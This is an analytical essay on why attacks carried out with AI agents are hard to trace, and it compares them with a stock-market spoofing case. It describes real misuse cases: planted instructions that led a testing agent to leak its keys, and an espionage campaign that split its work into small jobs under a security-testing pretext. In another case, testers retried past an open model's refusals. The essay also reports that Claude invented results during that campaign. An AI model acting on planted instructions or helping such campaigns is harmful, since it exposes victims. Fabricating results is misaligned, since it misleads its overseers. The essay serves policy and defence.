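Dana's employer has reasons to give every agent a named owner and keep an accurate log, but a criminal has none. Some attackers act under someone else's identity, so the trail leads to the wrong person. Others act where nobody keeps a record. Traders used the first method long before AI agents existed.

| Route | Where the trail leads | What may still expose the attacker |
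|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or account | The key's owner | Activity that doesn't match the owner's own records |
| Invented or hired account holder | Nobody, or a stand-in | Payments, and features that many accounts share |
| Resold access | The reseller | The reseller's customer records |
| Someone else's agent | That agent's principal | The planted instructions, and whoever gained |
| Downloaded model | No model provider | Records at the services the agent contacts |
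| Service that keeps no logs or ignores requests | The service | Other companies' logs and payment records |
| Harm split into small tasks | Several tasks that look harmless | Comparison across sessions and companies |

### Stolen keys and accounts

A thief who copies a company's key to an AI model can sell the key, use computing power that the company pays for, and hide their identity, because the provider's records show the company as the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives examples of all three. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist mixed the attack traffic with the owners' normal traffic and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

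Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator with only the provider's account records would have suspected the key's owner of those attacks.

Microsoft sued over this kind of theft in December 2024, as TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* reports. Microsoft alleged that a network it calls Storm-2139 used keys stolen from customers to reach its Azure OpenAI Service and make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers in the network: people who built the tools, people who distributed them, and users who made the images.

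At first, Microsoft could not name any of the ten defendants. By February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four, who appeared to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also traced one person to Austria and identified another in Illinois, whom it left out in case of a criminal prosecution. All six had allegedly built or supplied the tools. Microsoft knew four of the seven users it was suing only by an alias, and the other three only by the country where they seemed to live. The suppliers ran websites and published code, which gave investigators more leads.

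Binding a key to the owner's software makes a copied key useless by itself, but many services still accept unbound keys. An owner can also compare the provider's list of requests with its own log to find requests it didn't make. That works only if the owner keeps a log and checks it, and many of these thefts began when companies left keys exposed in public code.

### Invented customers, resellers and hired firms

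Instead of stealing an account, an attacker can open one in a false name. Anthropic says that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba did this to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. At its peak, the operation sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation, but the episode illustrates that a ban may barely hinder someone with spare accounts.

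Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban the accounts together. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity, but Anthropic describes one criminal who used automation to complete identity checks on other websites and also tricked real people into completing them. When a tricked person completes the check, the service receives a genuine document from someone innocent.

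Resale adds another layer between the user and the provider. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic could learn about them only from the contents of their requests. One user had submitted surveillance footage of a particular person, and Anthropic judged that the user was probably linked to the Chinese military.

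A provider can require resellers to attach a code for each end user, but an unauthorised reseller has a strong incentive to leave it out. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

Hiring someone else to run the agent can hide the principal even when investigators know the deployer. Anthropic found about 70 fake news sites that published political articles in some 20 languages. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting and a single operator account, which led to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The articles took different political sides for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. The agency's contracts and bank records might identify them, but investigators would need a court's help to get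 those records.

### The traders behind Avalon's account

US stockbrokers faced a similar problem with master accounts, which a customer can divide into sub-accounts for different traders. NYSE explains that some customers divide them so much that neither the customer nor the broker may know who the traders are.

Avalon was a trading company registered in the Seychelles and based in Kyiv. It used mostly foreign traders and had a master account at Lek Securities, a New York broker. Its traders practised layering, a form of spoofing that uses several false orders at different prices, and traded shares to move the prices of options. According to NYSE Arca, the misconduct lasted from October 2010 to June 2015. SEC Actions' *SEC Prevails in Manipulation Case* puts the illicit profits at more than $25 million.

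If the Consolidated Audit Trail had existed then, it would have led investigators to Avalon's account, but not necessarily to the trader who placed a given order, because the broker might not have known that trader's name.

A bigger problem than finding Avalon was that its broker, Lek, was supposed to act as a gatekeeper and didn't. The SEC alleged that Sergey Pustelnik, who helped control Avalon, got a job at Lek and handled Avalon's account there. He received commissions from Lek and a share of Avalon's profits. According to an SEC notice on the settlement, the agency had accused Lek of loosening its controls on layering after Avalon complained about them. The market access rule, which makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange, was in force for most of that time.

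Nasdaq (2019) found that Lek had kept the account because it was profitable, despite many warning signs and investigations by FINRA, the SEC and several exchanges. According to a second decision by Nasdaq (2019), Avalon began as a sub-account at another broker before it came to Lek. The sub-account was inside a larger account that FINRA was investigating, and Pustelnik had handled that account as well.

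A jury found against Avalon in November 2019. The SEC said afterward that Lek and its chief executive had settled and admitted that the trading was manipulative. The court ordered Avalon and its two principals to pay $7.5 million each. According to the SEC (2022), an appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022, more than 11 years after the scheme began.

A rule that makes model providers or payment firms identify their customers could fail in the same way. A company that earns fees from a suspicious customer will enforce the rule only if it expects to lose more than those fees by ignoring it.

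### Hijacked accounts and hijacked agents

Other traders have broken into strangers' brokerage accounts. In January 2012, the SEC charged a Latvian trader, Igors Nagaicevs, with making about $850,000 by using hijacked accounts to move share prices while he traded the same shares through his own account. In Japan, criminals used hijacked accounts to make unauthorised trades worth more than ¥500 billion in the first half of 2025.

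The orders lead only to the accounts' owners, so an investigator has to look for someone who repeatedly profited when such accounts traded. That is harder if the profitable account is also anonymous. The SEC said Nagaicevs reached the market through trading firms that had not registered as brokers, and it charged those firms too.

An attacker can do much the same with someone else's AI agent. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would process. The system released the keys it held, including keys to models from several providers. The criminal used those keys to continue attacking the company and others, and later tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Because the company's system released the keys and the later attacks used them, both the leak and those attacks traced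 back to the victim.

A log of what the agent read can help show that somebody hijacked it, as the reruns of Dana's agent did, but not who wrote the planted instructions. To identify that person, investigators have to find out where the message came from and who received the keys or the money.

### How much downloadable models take out of reach

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where its developer can't see what it does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI's July 2026 study of these models' hacking abilities, points out that monitoring and bans "cannot be universally applied" once a model is public, and that nobody can recall the copies. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

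The July study found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reached a similar figure with a different index. The gap looks smaller on general abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May estimate of four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

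These figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the latest and most worrying comparison, reports that the open-weight Kimi model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5, released in June, attacked a real open-source project during the institute's July test. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so a model with similar hacking skills can now run on computers that no provider monitors.

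A rule that required only providers of hosted models to identify users and keep logs would therefore cover the newest abilities for roughly three to ten months. After that, an attacker could get similar abilities without leaving a record at a provider. For harms that don't require the best models, such as a forged invoice or the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, the rule would miss anyone willing to install a model.

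Open-weight models can already produce serious attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

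An attacker who runs a model privately usually still leaves records elsewhere, however, because most harmful actions involve somebody else's computer. If the sub-agent that sent Dana's forged invoice had run on a downloaded model, there would be no provider records, but the email service would still have the message and the bank would still have the payment. Attackers also need to rent servers to run many of the largest models, and investigators can examine the rental company's customer account and payment records. This lead will often be missing in the future, as home computers become able to run more capable models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

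Records at the receiving service can't help if no outside service was involved, for example when someone uses a model to plan an attack or make abusive images and keeps the results. They are also weak evidence of identity if the attacker opened the email account under a false name. A service could refuse agents without proof that an identified person is behind them, but an agent can pose as a human visitor, as many products already do by default. To prevent this, the service would have to demand proof from its human users too.

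### Services that keep no logs or ignore requests

Some companies, including certain virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address, promise not to keep records, but not all of them keep that promise. In 2016 the FBI asked the VPN company Private Internet Access about a man suspected of sending bomb threats. The company had almost nothing to give, and the FBI charged him using other evidence. A year later, another VPN company, PureVPN, turned out to have records that linked a suspected stalker's home and workplace to the same account, although it had advertised that it kept no logs.

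Some business customers can also arrange for model providers not to store their prompts. The provider still knows which business holds the account, so an investigator would be unable to read the request but could start with that business.

A foreign company or suspect may ignore a court, so in the Storm-2139 case Microsoft pursued the parts of the network that depended on American companies. It argued that a court in Virginia had authority because the defendants used an Amazon server in the state and web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are managed by organisations based there. A court order let Microsoft take over one of the network's websites. Taking over a website can disrupt an operation and yield evidence, but it can't force a defendant in Iran to appear in court.

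Governments can also make an uncooperative service harder to use by imposing sanctions. In February 2025 the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company they accused of supplying ransomware gangs. Sanctions deter banks and suppliers that want to keep working in those countries from dealing with a sanctioned host. They have less effect on one that takes payment in cryptocurrency and buys from local suppliers.

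### The espionage campaign that looked like security testing

Attackers can also use a provider that keeps full logs and make each request look innocent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators whose software divided attacks on about 30 organisations into small jobs, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. The software kept track of the overall plan, so the plan never had to appear in the requests to Claude. The operators also pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

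A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person reviewed the work in two to ten minutes.

Checks on individual requests missed the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected it in mid-September 2025 because the activity persisted. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities. Reviewing all of an account's activity can therefore reveal a plan that no single request shows. A more patient attacker could make this harder by working slowly or spreading the jobs over more accounts.

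Spreading the work across several companies is harder to counter. In a 2026 case, the people behind more than 20 dating apps used Claude to write roughly 2.36 million messages from invented people in two weeks. They used another company's model to suggest replies for paid human helpers and a third model to make pictures. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the app was charging a deceived customer for every message. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies, and to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

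Such sharing is voluntary, and each company sees only part of the case when it decides whether it has anything to share. Exchanging customers' prompts also reduces those customers' privacy. Providers could limit this by sharing network addresses, payment details and descriptions of methods first, then asking a court for the contents of the prompts.

Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage to a group sponsored by the Chinese state but published no evidence for this. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) noted that the disclosure also lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations look for the same attacker. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes two security researchers: Kevin Beaumont, who made the same complaint, and Daniel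 Card, who called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

LeCun's remark is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't bear on whether the attack happened. The missing evidence is a better objection, because outsiders can't check who was responsible or how much the AI did alone. Anthropic did include some unflattering details, such as Claude inventing results and claiming to have passwords that didn't work, which it would probably have left out of an advertisement. It is reasonable to believe the campaign took place and to treat the attribution to China as unproven. Even if the attribution is right, it identifies a government and not the individuals who carried out the attack.

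### What gave attackers away in 2026

Part of that criticism does not apply to Anthropic's September 2026 disclosures, which include network addresses, web domains and, in several cases, reasons for the attribution. They also suggest that capable attackers make ordinary mistakes. One member of the ShinyHunters-linked group left his server's address and several of his credentials exposed. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company.

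Evidence from outside the provider also helped. Anthropic investigated a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company. The research group's reporting also helped confirm who was involved. In another case, Anthropic judged that a Russian espionage group that attacked Ukrainian officials was probably linked to Midnight Blizzard, partly because of similarities to earlier public reports about Midnight Blizzard.

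Investigators used to treat a highly skilled attack as a sign that a government was behind it. AI has made that clue less useful. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic now finds lone criminals can work at a similar level with AI's help.

These cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are, because they include only people Anthropic caught using its own models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but banning an account doesn't require knowing who opened it. Attackers who used only downloaded models would not appear in these figures.

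### Whether tracing burdens only the honest

Critics of identity rules argue that honest people comply while determined criminals get around them. Evidence from finance partly supports this. In an experiment reported in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up anonymous companies and wrote to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for the proper identification that international standards called for, and in 22% it asked for none. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, even though banks check all their customers.

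The response to the fraud in the Avalon case also restricted honest customers. As part of the settlement, a court largely barred Lek from offering intraday trading to foreign customers, so any who had traded that way honestly through Lek had to go elsewhere.

Supporters reply that a rule can be worthwhile without stopping everyone if it makes wrongdoing more expensive and catches people who make mistakes. The Avalon case also supports their argument, because Avalon needed a broker that would tolerate its trading and a partner working inside that broker. Avalon had to pay each extra participant, and each knew about the scheme and left records that the SEC could use. AI attackers also spend money and effort on stolen keys, replacement accounts and resold access, which they would not need if providers asked no questions.

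Neither side can measure deterrence from cases like these, because people deterred by a rule never appear in court records. The low share of criminal money that authorities seize doesn't measure it either, because it leaves out crimes that the checks prevented.

The critics are most convincing when they argue against requiring everyone to register with a model provider, because a determined attacker can download a model or buy a false identity. Their argument is weaker against keeping records at email services, banks and other places where harm takes effect. Those records cover an attacker's actions whichever model produced them, and most honest people already have accounts there. The records would still identify only the account, so investigators would have to trace payments or find a mistake by the attacker to identify the person.

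Stricter checks could also make stolen identities more valuable, and their owners would suffer some of the harm. If a thief used a company's key for three weeks, the company might have to convince its customers, its insurer and the police that it had not attacked anyone. This would be much easier if it had kept its own record of the calls its agents made.
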